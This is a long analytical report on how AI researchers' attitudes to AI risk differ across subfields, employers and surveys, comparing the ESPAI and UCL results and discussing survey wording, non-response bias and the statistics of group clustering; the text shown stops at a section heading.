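# How Attitudes to AI Risk Vary Across the Subfields and Networks of Machine Learning

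## What would it mean for views on AI risk to cluster?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Nearly everything now called artificial intelligence comes from it, and the researchers who build these systems disagree about how dangerous they are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a range of views among computer scientists, from Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, to Yann LeCun, who believes the chance is effectively zero. "AI risk" here covers any serious harm from AI, from biased hiring software to human extinction, so this report specifies which harm each figure below refers to.

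Disagreement on that scale might follow the field's social structure. Language researchers might be worried while vision researchers are not, or academics might lean one way and industry researchers the other. Alternatively, every department and conference might include both worried and unworried researchers.

### How machine learning divides

Researchers work in subfields, which have their own problems and often their own venues. Some subfields are named after a method, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Others are named after a task, such as computer vision or natural language processing. Someone who trains a robot to see by trial and reward belongs to both kinds, which is one reason clean boundaries are hard to draw. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) separated subfields using the subject labels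 on arXiv, the server where most of the field posts its papers. Papers posted under four labels (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language) over a little more than four years had 165,226 different authors.

Two smaller communities formed around AI's dangers. People in AI safety try to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, including very capable future ones. People in AI ethics study fairness, accountability and social effects, mostly in systems already in use.

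Conferences matter more than journals in this field. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the large general conferences for machine learning, while AAAI and IJCAI cover artificial intelligence more broadly. Vision and language researchers also have specialised conferences. The research project AI Impacts invited authors from the five general conferences and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to the 2023 round of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it also ran in 2016, 2022 and 2024. These six venues also share authors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 3,270 people opened the 2023 survey, and that 529 of them had published both at NeurIPS or ICML and at one of the other four venues.

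Researchers can also be grouped by employer. Of those who answered O'Donovan and colleagues' survey in 2024, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government. A handful of companies, known as frontier laboratories, train the most capable general systems. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All of these groups include researchers at different career stages and in different regions.

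### Five attitudes that share a name

"Concern about AI risk" runs together at least five attitudes, where an attitude is a person's stated view on one question.

One is the probability of catastrophe. ESPAI asks how likely it is that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", or extinction-level risk for short. Other surveys use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. The 272 experts surveyed judged 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of reaching that level under business as usual. Those figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction-level risk.

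Concern about present harms is a separate question, and the answers depend on whether a survey asks people to rate harms or rank them. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most, about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could still have answered "misinformation". Ratings are ambiguous too, as Grace and colleagues concede of their own questions, since people may be alarmed by a scenario because they think it is likely or because it would be terrible.

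Experts on a single panel can also disagree widely about timing, meaning when AI will reach some level of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Events can settle a question of timing like this without changing a person's view of the danger.

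Researchers come closest to agreement on giving safety research more priority. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 70% of those asked wanted society to prioritize it more. But the question's examples ranged from making algorithms easier to interpret to public policy, so respondents could say yes without holding any particular view on extinction. The same population is almost evenly divided on slowing development. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the ESPAI paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), reports that 35% would feel most optimistic with slower progress over the next five years and 38% with faster progress.

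A vision researcher might put extinction-level risk at 1% and expect human-level AI late in the century. Having watched police forces buy face recognition, she might also rate surveillance an extreme concern. She might want far more money for safety research, by which she means tests for error and bias, but oppose any general slowdown because her own work is on tumour detection. She would score high on present harms and research priority, and low on the other three measures. A headline could accurately describe her as either concerned or unconcerned about AI risk, depending on which measure it used.

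Real survey answers show the same thing. In Field's survey of 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable were more likely than the doubters to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though the researchers who gave these two answers were not necessarily the same individuals. Still, inferring this group's attitude to speed from its attitude to danger would have given the wrong answer.

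It follows that views might cluster on one of these attitudes and not on another, and a finding about one does not carry over.

### Variation between groups and within them

Clustering, as the word is used from here on, is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between groups and not within them. Statisticians measure variation by the variance: take each person's distance from the mean, square it, and average the squares. The standard deviation is the square root of that. When people belong to groups, the total splits exactly into two parts:

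total variance = between-group variance + within-group variance

The between-group part is the variance that would remain if everyone gave their own group's mean answer. The within-group part is the average variance inside the groups. The between-group share of the total variance ranges from 0, when all groups have the same mean, to 1, when everyone within each group gives the same answer but the groups differ.

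Group membership can explain little of the variation in estimates of extinction-level risk even when one group's mean is double the other's. For example, two groups of equal size might have mean estimates of 10% and 20%, each with a standard deviation of 23 points, the spread that Grace and colleagues found among 1,321 researchers. Each group's mean lies 5 points from the overall mean of 15%, so the between-group variance is 5² = 25. The within-group variance is 23² = 529. Membership therefore explains 25 / 554 of the variation, or about 4.5%.

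Knowing which group a person belongs to would barely help to predict their answer. Guessing the overall mean for everyone would give a typical error of 23.5 points, and guessing each group's own mean would reduce it only to 23.0. The ten-point gap between the groups would still be real. With 660 people in each group, its standard error would be about 1.3 points, so the gap would pass any test of significance. A paper could therefore truthfully report a large and highly significant difference between two subfields even though it would be hard to tell from one person's answer which subfield they belonged to.

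With that spread, the groups' means would have to be 46 points apart for membership to explain half the variation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard where the organisers put a version of the ESPAI question to their audience. The mean answer was 50.5%, against 16.2% among ESPAI's researchers, a gap of about 34 points. The audience had chosen to come, the wording differed slightly, and the two surveys were more than two years apart. If the audience's answers were as spread out as the researchers', and the two groups were of equal size, membership would explain about 36% of the variation.

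Field's survey allows a rough estimate of how much group membership explains views within the profession. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57, with an overall standard deviation of 1.19. Given the sizes of the groups, membership explains roughly a fifth of the variation. Almost all of that comes from the safety researchers, about ten people whom Field mostly recruited through one fellowship. Without them, the division between university and industry explains about 1%. The result therefore depends on which groups an analyst compares, and on whether one of them consists of people who took up their work because they were already worried. It also depends on how small the groups are, because splitting a group never reduces the share of variation explained,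 and that share reaches 100% when each person is a separate group.

The word "cluster" can also mislead. Field writes that experts "cluster into two viewpoints", AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. These are clusters of beliefs, meaning that people who hold one belief in a cluster tend to hold the others. This could be true even if every university, company and subfield contained the two camps in the same proportions.

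### Why the mean and the median can disagree

Estimates of extinction-level risk pile up near zero and trail off towards 100, a shape that statisticians call skewed. On the ESPAI question the mean was 16.2% and the median, the answer of the person in the middle, was 5%. Nine imaginary researchers are enough to reproduce this:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 40, 72

Their mean is 16.2, their median is 5, and their standard deviation is 23, all as in the survey. A second group might give the same answers, except that its two most worried members say 20 each. Its mean would be 8.2, and its median would still be 5. The first group would then look twice as worried as the second when compared by mean, but equally worried when compared by median. Both comparisons are correct, because the groups differ only in how worried their most worried members are, which doesn't affect the median.

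Change over time can be missed in the same way. Grace and colleagues report that the mean probability ESPAI respondents gave to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. Respondents' use of round numbers makes the median even less likely to move. AI Impacts calculates in its methods *FAQ* that the answers at the 45th and 47.5th percentiles of the extinction questions were also 5%, so a fair number of unconcerned people could join or leave the sample without changing the median.

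Variance has the opposite weakness. It squares distances, so the researcher who answered 72 supplies about two-thirds of the variance among the nine. When answers are skewed, a measure of clustering can therefore depend on a few people at the top of the scale. It is sensible to compare the means, the medians and a simple count, such as the share of each group that gives at least 10%, and to be suspicious when only one of them shows a difference.

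### Networks, and who "AI researchers" are

Researchers can be grouped by whom they write papers with, as well as by subfield or employer. A co-authorship network is a graph in which each researcher is a point and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. Densely connected parts of the graph are communities, which can be identified without naming them in advance in a questionnaire. People tend to form ties with others like them, a tendency known as homophily. But a co-authorship network contains no data on opinions, and surveys of opinion usually don't record collaborators. Views on AI risk may differ between co-authors and may be shared by communities that never write together.

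Writers and officials regularly cite "what AI researchers think", but the phrase can support nearly opposite claims. Half of ESPAI's respondents put extinction-level risk at 5% or more, while about 3% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents called existential risk their main worry. Both results can be right because they measure different attitudes. Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read ESPAI's questions and declined to take part because, in Dietterich's view, the framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

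Clustering also creates a sampling problem that better wording can't fix. In the earlier example of two groups with means of 10% and 20%, a survey with four respondents from the first group for each one from the second would produce a mean of 12%. Reversing the proportions would raise it to 18%, even if nobody's views changed. If the groups had the same mean, the choice of whom to invite would hardly matter. It is encouraging that ESPAI's 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML answered much as the full sample from all six venues did. But all six are general venues, so the comparison doesn't show how people who publish only at the specialised vision or language conferences would have answered.

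## What do surveys say about AI researchers as a whole, and how far can they be trusted?

AI Impacts ran ESPAI for the fourth time in 2024 and collected answers from 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the outlook as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". By that summary, researchers expected advanced AI earlier than in previous rounds and remained unsure whether it would go well. AI Impacts calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers up to then, but its own list shows that the 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 respondents. Critics have focused on the 2023 round, so most of the figures below come from it.

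In summer 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed researchers and found that about 3% worry most about existential risk. This seems to conflict with ESPAI's median of 5%, mostly because the two surveys asked different questions. Unrepresentative samples could also shift both results by a fair amount.

### How ESPAI works

For the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it expanded the list to the six venues named earlier and emailed every author whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. The email described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid about 2,000 respondents $50 each. Before the launch, volunteers thought aloud as they worked through the questions, so that the team could find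 misleading wording.

The questions have barely changed since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the rounds can be compared. The table gives two results from the first three rounds. "Extremely bad" refers to the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity, with human extinction as the example. The dates are for high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

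| Round | Venues | Respondents | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |

The expected date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The median estimate of danger did not change in either period.

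No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. To fit in more questions, AI Impacts showed most of them to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents. Only about a quarter of the sample answered a question about extinction within a hundred years, which may have confused some readers. The rest answered one of two similar questions instead, and AI Impacts reports that at least 95% of respondents answered some version.

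Random routing also makes it possible to test whether the survey's wording affects the answers. Because respondents see versions chosen at random, the groups who see different versions should be similar. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is the cause.

Grace and colleagues used three versions of the extinction question in 2023. The general version, about "future AI advances", had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16%. A version limited to the next hundred years had the same median and a mean of 14%. The third version, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, had a median of 10% and a mean of 19%. All respondents also answered the broader question about long-run outcomes, dividing 100% among five possibilities from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Across the four questions, between 38% and 51% of respondents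 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Even so, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which is about a third of the whole sample. Many pessimists were also uncertain, with 59% giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

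Respondents also worried about outcomes other than extinction. AI Impacts listed eleven scenarios for the next 30 years, and at least a third of respondents thought each one deserved substantial or extreme concern. For six of them, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality, more than half did.

### An open question with a different answer

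O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters. They argue that asking for a probability hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion in a field and gives people no chance to describe risk in their own terms, so they asked an open question instead. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an account from the same team, presents the answers as evidence of current perceptions of risk, not as predictions.

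The team drew 99,516 names at random from its list of authors on arXiv, sent each an invitation and two reminders, and offered no payment. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 of them, of whom 3,718 wrote a response to the open question. Topic-modelling software proved unhelpful for sorting these responses, so one researcher categorised a tenth of them by hand. The team then revised the scheme and applied it to the rest, assigning each response up to three of 51 categories.

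Malicious use was the top concern, followed closely by misuse (9.9%), then misinformation and lost jobs (7.1%). Many other concerns stood at 4% or 5% each, including bias, privacy and the public's poor understanding of AI. Hype (5.1%) ranked above existential risk. One respondent in the malicious-use category was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about what people would do with much less capable systems.

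The respondents were also mostly optimistic. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks were greater. Researchers and the public picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

Two other surveys also suggest that AI researchers are positive about AI but not relaxed about it. Bao and colleagues, whose work O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they rated both its risks and its benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw high risks and high benefits. About 21% were plainly positive and 9.5% were sceptical.

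A smaller survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, covered 475 members. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Asked about priorities, 77% chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% chose pursuing AGI directly. Neither question measured how likely members think a catastrophe is, though people sometimes read such results as evidence that researchers aren't worried. A member could doubt that scaling will lead to AGI but expect some other method to get there, and someone who wants an acceptable balance of risk and benefit could think the risks are small or enormous.

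### How both results can be true

ESPAI respondents each estimated the probability of a danger named in the survey, while UCL respondents had to think of a danger themselves and could give only the one that worried them most. People who have hardly considered extinction can still give an estimate when asked, and many did. In ESPAI's 2023 round, people who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else. But few people who remember the subject only from a couple of conversations would name it as their greatest worry. People who have thought little about extinction could easily account for a large part of both results.

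The 3% figure also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. If each answer went into one of 51 categories and the answers were spread evenly, each category would hold about 2%. "Alignment and control", the worry that AI systems will not do what people want, was a separate category with 4.0%. Had the team merged it with existential risk, the total could have reached 7%, about the same as jobs. Merging malicious use with misuse would have produced a category of up to 20%. Most such changes would not alter the order of the list, and existential risk would not come top under any reasonable scheme. But 3% is the share of people who gave one particular kind of answer, and it does not show how the other 97% would have answered a direct question about extinction.

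ESPAI's own results support this reading. Its respondents gave sizeable probabilities to extinction, and more than half were also seriously concerned about false information and inequality, as one would expect if the UCL answers came from much the same kind of people.

The two surveys sampled somewhat different groups, though. ESPAI invited people who had published at six selective venues, while the arXiv list also includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. The surveys also took place about eight months apart. Either difference might account for a few points, but finding out how many would require a survey that asked the same people both questions.

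Answers about the speed of AI development also depend on the wording of the question. According to Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten of the UCL respondents opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29% were in favour. In ESPAI, slightly more people wanted faster progress than slower. This need not mean that the UCL respondents were more cautious, because 27% of ESPAI's respondents preferred the current pace, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*, and most of them would presumably reject "as fast as possible" too. Only 15.6% of ESPAI's respondents wanted progress to be "much faster", though that was three times the share that wanted it "much slower".

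### The people who didn't answer

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took its survey. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL report a response rate of 7.6% for their own survey, which AI Impacts puts at 4%. Both figures are right, because the higher one counts everybody who started the survey and the lower one counts the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed. AI Impacts also complains that the UCL team apparently threw out a fifth of its completed surveys. According to their paper, they kept only people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form, which is an ordinary explanation for the exclusions.

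ESPAI's response rate of 15% is fairly good for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts cites an analysis by Hamilton (2003) that found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but put the expected rate for surveys of that size at only around 10%. Even with a normal response rate, the results can be skewed if the people who answer hold different views from those who don't, an error known as non-response bias. A larger sample doesn't correct this. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, the standard error of ESPAI's mean is only about 0.6 points, but that figure covers random sampling error and takes no account of who chose to reply.

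A survey like this can establish very little without assumptions about the people who didn't answer. Suppose AI Impacts invited 20,000 researchers, 3,000 answered, and 1,200 of those (40%) were concerned about extinction-level risk. The true share of everyone invited could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 17,000 were concerned, to 91%, if all of them were.

A more plausible assumption than either extreme is that concerned researchers were twice as likely to answer as unconcerned ones. To produce the survey's results, the 20,000 would then have to include 5,000 concerned researchers, of whom 24% answered, and 15,000 unconcerned ones, of whom 12% answered. That gives 1,200 and 1,800 replies, for an overall response rate of 15%. Concerned researchers would make up 40% of those who replied but only 25% of the 20,000.

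The general rule is short. If a share *s* of respondents is concerned, and concerned people are *k* times as likely to respond, then

true share = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

If 40% of respondents are concerned (*s* = 40%) and concerned researchers are twice as likely to answer as others (*k* = 2), the true share is 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.2), or 25%. For the true share to be 10%, concerned researchers would have to be six times as likely to answer.

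How large could *k* be? Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, accepts that AI safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part, and a few have written to check that their colleagues were invited. But she argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, a group that should include nearly everyone in AI safety who responded.

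Other researchers decline to take the survey because they dislike it, as Thomas Dietterich did. Grace mentions a "tiny informal poll" in which such objections might have explained about a tenth of refusals, but doubts that the real figure is so high. About 490 of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey answered nothing. They could see at most three pages of questions, and extinction came up only on the third.

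Each of these groups allows a rough test. The table applies deliberately harsh assumptions to the imaginary survey in which 40% of respondents were concerned.

| Assumption | True share of concerned researchers |
|---|---|
| Respondents are typical | 40% |
| A tenth of non-respondents refused on principle, and all of these are unconcerned | 37% |
| All the people who opened the survey and left are unconcerned | 34% |
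| All respondents with a particular interest in the subject are concerned, and are left out | 33% |
| Concerned researchers were twice as likely to answer | 25% |
| Concerned researchers were six times as likely to answer | 10% |

None of the three groups that Grace discusses biases the results much alone. A twofold imbalance would need another source, such as thousands of researchers who guessed that the survey was about the far future, weren't very interested, and deleted the email. The vague invitation and the $50 make this less likely, since people will answer a survey for money even if its topic doesn't interest them. AI Impacts also found that emails with different logos and affiliations drew similar response rates. It did find that women and people who had studied in Asia responded less often than others, and that their views differed somewhat. Overall, this evidence makes a large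 imbalance improbable, but it can't rule out a moderate one, because nobody knows the opinions of the 85% who didn't respond.

A moderate difference in response rates could change ESPAI's best-known figure, the median of 5%. The answer at the 45th percentile was also 5%, so at least 55% of respondents must have said 5% or more. If exactly 55% did, and they were over about 22% more likely to respond than the rest, the corrected median would be below 5%. The share of researchers who give a 10% chance or more is less sensitive to such differences. Even if these researchers were twice as likely to respond, correcting for this would lower the reported range of 38% to 51% only to between 23% and 35%. It is therefore safer to conclude from ESPAI that a large minority of AI researchers put the chance of something like extinction at 10% or more than that the typical researcher puts it at 5%.

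The same formula shows why non-response can't explain the gap between ESPAI and the UCL survey. If both had measured the same thing, and the true share of researchers worried about extinction was 38%, the UCL survey would have found 3% only if worried researchers were about twenty times less likely to answer than their colleagues. If anything, one would expect worried researchers to be more likely to answer an unpaid survey, since interest in the subject is the main reason to reply.

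Scientific American reports critics' objections to AI Impacts' funding links, and O'Donovan and colleagues describe the organisation as focused on existential risk. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias in order to reintroduce it another way.

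This is a fair answer to a charge of manipulating the results, and there is no evidence that anyone did. It doesn't address the milder worry that people choose questions about what interests them. A group that worries about extinction will ask how probable it is. The same applies to the UCL team, which presents its 3% as a "corrective" to AI safety's emphasis on speculative long-term risks and chose a question on which a remote danger was unlikely to do well against nearer ones.

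### Questions that assume the answer

Dietterich objected to the survey's framing in general, and also pointed out to Scientific American that some questions require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will one day exist. He argues that once people have made that assumption, almost any answer can be used to support an alarmist story. Not every researcher accepts the assumption; Tech Brew reports that only 51% of the UCL respondents thought AGI was inevitable.

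The point is valid but limited. A researcher might think there is a 20% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance that they would be disastrous if they did. The overall chance of disaster by that route is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. A report that quoted only the conditional 10% would make this researcher look five times as worried as they are.

The question about long-run outcomes asks respondents to assume that machines will surpass people at everything, but the three questions about extinction don't. They refer only to "future AI advances" or to advanced AI. Their medians were 5%, 5% and 10%, against 5% for the long-run question, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the estimates. The order of the questions could still have done so. Respondents reached the extinction questions near the end, after many others about superhuman machines, and spending a quarter of an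 hour imagining such machines may make disaster easier to imagine too. Randomly assigning respondents to different versions can't detect this effect if it influences everyone.

The answers to the two questions were also inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI might cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19%, while the group asked about AI in general gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, and chance may explain part of the gap. The likelier explanation is that a specific story sounds more plausible than a general possibility, and most people in the field have heard the story about loss of control.

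### What does "5%" mean?

People rarely have to distinguish a 5% risk from a 0.01% risk, and some respondents may write 5% to mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out", even if what they have in mind is closer to 0.01%. If many people did this, the median would reflect a loose way of saying "very unlikely" rather than a considered probability.

The evidence on how far to trust these answers is mixed. The mean was 14% when the question covered a hundred years and 16% when it had no time limit. The first figure should be lower, so respondents as a group seem to have paid some attention to the question. The 38% to 51% who gave at least 10% are also unlikely to have meant "practically zero". On the other hand, the mean for an "extremely bad" outcome, a similar danger, was only 9% when respondents had to divide 100% among five possibilities, compared with 14% to 19% when they were asked directly.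 AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that Zhang and colleagues had got a median of 2%, not 5%, with a similar but not identical question.

Estimates of dates are even less reliable. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming people at every task, and the other half for the chance that machines would do so by a given year. Answers to the first wording put a 50% chance 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two equal weight. Respondents were also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. That sounds like nearly the same event, but the answer was 2116. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the gap is so large.

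The dates also depend on analysts' statistical choices. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and an analyst has to fit a curve to each set of three and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows by reanalysing the data. The extinction figures involve neither step, because they are medians of the raw answers.

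Grace and colleagues warn readers not to treat any of these forecasts as a reliable guide, since their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting. Even if the forecasts are wrong, they can be used to compare groups of researchers as long as they record what the researchers think. Some faults don't affect that comparison. If everybody who writes 5% really means 1%, a worried subfield will still give higher estimates than an unworried one.

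Careless or arbitrary answers do more harm because they add variation within every group, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. In the earlier example of two groups with means of 10% and 20%, membership explained about 4.5% of the variation. If half of the variance within each group were noise from the question, membership would explain nearly 9% of the variation in what people actually believed. If worried researchers are more likely to respond in one subfield than in another, non-response may create a false difference between the subfields or hide a real one.

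### Opinions since 2024

Neither ESPAI's 2024 round nor the UCL survey can show how researchers' views have changed since. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026 and signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, is one sign that opinion may have shifted, at least inside the leading companies. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman are among those who comment on it.

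A petition has no response rate, because it counts the people who signed but not those who declined or never saw it. The 1,386 signatures therefore can't show what share of any company's staff agrees. The petition also asks only for the means to slow down if the need arises, which is a milder request than a slowdown. Someone who told ESPAI in 2023 that they would like faster progress could have signed it without changing their mind.

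## Do views differ between research subfields?

Views may well differ between subfields, but there is little direct evidence. Most of it comes from a 2022 survey of language researchers, a comparison of conference venues within ESPAI, and 97 interviews, which are too few to divide among a dozen areas. The clearest gap is between people who work on catastrophic risk and everyone else. It is also the hardest to interpret, because people who chose to work on catastrophic risk may already have been worried about it.

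### Language researchers in 2022

Natural language processing (NLP) is the subfield that builds systems for reading and writing text. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues polled NLP researchers in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They wanted to know where researchers stood on the field's controversies and whether they could guess their colleagues' answers, so only a small part of the questionnaire covered AI risk.

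The survey targeted the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the subfield's main scholarly society. AI Impacts writes to each person in its target group, but Michael and colleagues advertised through the ACL's mailing list, Twitter, WeChat and Slack, handed out stickers at the ACL's conference in Dublin, and sent personal invitations to some of the most prolific authors. They promised to give $10 to charity for each response. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 met the publication requirement, about 5% of the target group.

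This way of recruiting favoured some researchers over others. About 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, which Michael and colleagues consider one of the most likely sources of bias. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while the Asia-Pacific region accounted for 8% and 26%. Nearly three-quarters of respondents worked in universities.

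One statement was that AI systems' decisions could plausibly cause a disaster this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or weakly, but had no neutral option. Those who couldn't take a side could answer that the question was ill-posed or that they didn't know enough. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed at least weakly, with a random sampling error of about five percentage points either way.

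The statement drew many complaints. Some respondents thought nuclear war was too extreme a benchmark and would have accepted a milder version, so Michael and colleagues suspect that the 36% figure understates serious concern about AI's effects. Others objected to the word "decisions" because they believed that software makes none and that the people who choose its data, design and use are responsible for every harmful output. A researcher with this view could expect many disasters and still disagree with the statement.

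Roughly two-thirds of the respondents who thought a catastrophe plausible also expected NLP research to do the world more good than harm in future. This group made up 23% of all respondents. Overall, 87% expected more good than harm. Of those who did not expect a positive impact, 60% thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 32% of those who did.

NLP has its own subdivisions, such as machine translation, text generation and interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs). Respondents ticked every area that fitted their recent work, but the paper doesn't break down the catastrophe figures by area. Michael and colleagues report that no demographic category correlated strongly with any answer in the survey. The strongest correlation was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in answers. They list research area among their demographic questions, so any single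 area presumably explains no more than that, though all the areas together could explain more.

### Why 36% is hard to compare with ESPAI

Michael and colleagues found that 36% of language researchers considered a catastrophe plausible, while 38% to 51% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This is weak evidence that language researchers are slightly less worried than the rest of the field, because Michael and colleagues didn't ask how probable a catastrophe was, and people can mean very different probabilities by "plausible".

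In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" long-run outcomes at least a 5% chance, 38% at least a 10% chance, and about one in ten at least a 25% chance. If the same people had been asked whether such outcomes were plausible, anything from 10% to 58% of them might have agreed, depending on how likely an outcome had to be for them to call it plausible. A group with the same views could therefore easily have produced a figure of 36%.

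The two surveys also described different events. A disaster on the scale of nuclear war is less severe than extinction, so asking about it should raise agreement, but restricting the question to this century and to the systems' own decisions should lower it. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that wiped out humanity, "future AI advances", in ESPAI's wording, would have caused the extinction, but perhaps not a decision made by an AI system.

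Timing is less of a problem, because ESPAI's 2022 round ran from June to August. In that round, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The gap between 36% and 48% could reflect a real difference between language researchers and the wider field, or it could come entirely from wording and recruitment. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues describe earlier results, including the 36%, as broadly in line with their own, but note that those results vary considerably.

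### ESPAI by venue and by area

ESPAI's 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML answered much like the full six-venue sample on the questions that Grace and colleagues checked. But the full sample includes those same respondents, which makes any difference look smaller. If they made up half the sample and averaged 10%, while the other half averaged 20%, the comparison would be between 10% and 15%. The journal version more usefully compares the four new venues with the two original ones, and also reports similar opinions.

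This is good evidence that the choice among these six venues did not drive ESPAI's results. It is much weaker evidence about subfields, because each venue publishes work from many of them. Suppose vision researchers gave an average estimate of 8%, everyone else gave 18%, and vision researchers made up 30% of the authors at every venue. Each venue would then average 15%, and comparing venues would not reveal the ten-point gap. Even if vision researchers made up 20% of authors at one venue and 40% at another, the averages would be 16% and 14%, a difference of only two points.

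AI Impacts asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in for longest. It used the question to study the pace of progress. In 2023, 60% said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time there, and 17% said the first half. The preprint and AI Impacts' summary of the results compare respondents by employer, region of study, seniority and how much they had thought about the subject, but neither breaks down the risk answers by area. The anonymised responses are public, so if they include each person's area, anyone could make the comparison.

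Such an analysis could detect only fairly large differences. If the 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question were spread evenly over ten areas, each area would have about 132 people, and its mean would have a standard error of 2 points. Two areas would have to differ by about 5.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. Ten areas also make 45 possible pairs, and about two of them would pass that threshold by chance alone.

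### A hint from 97 interviews

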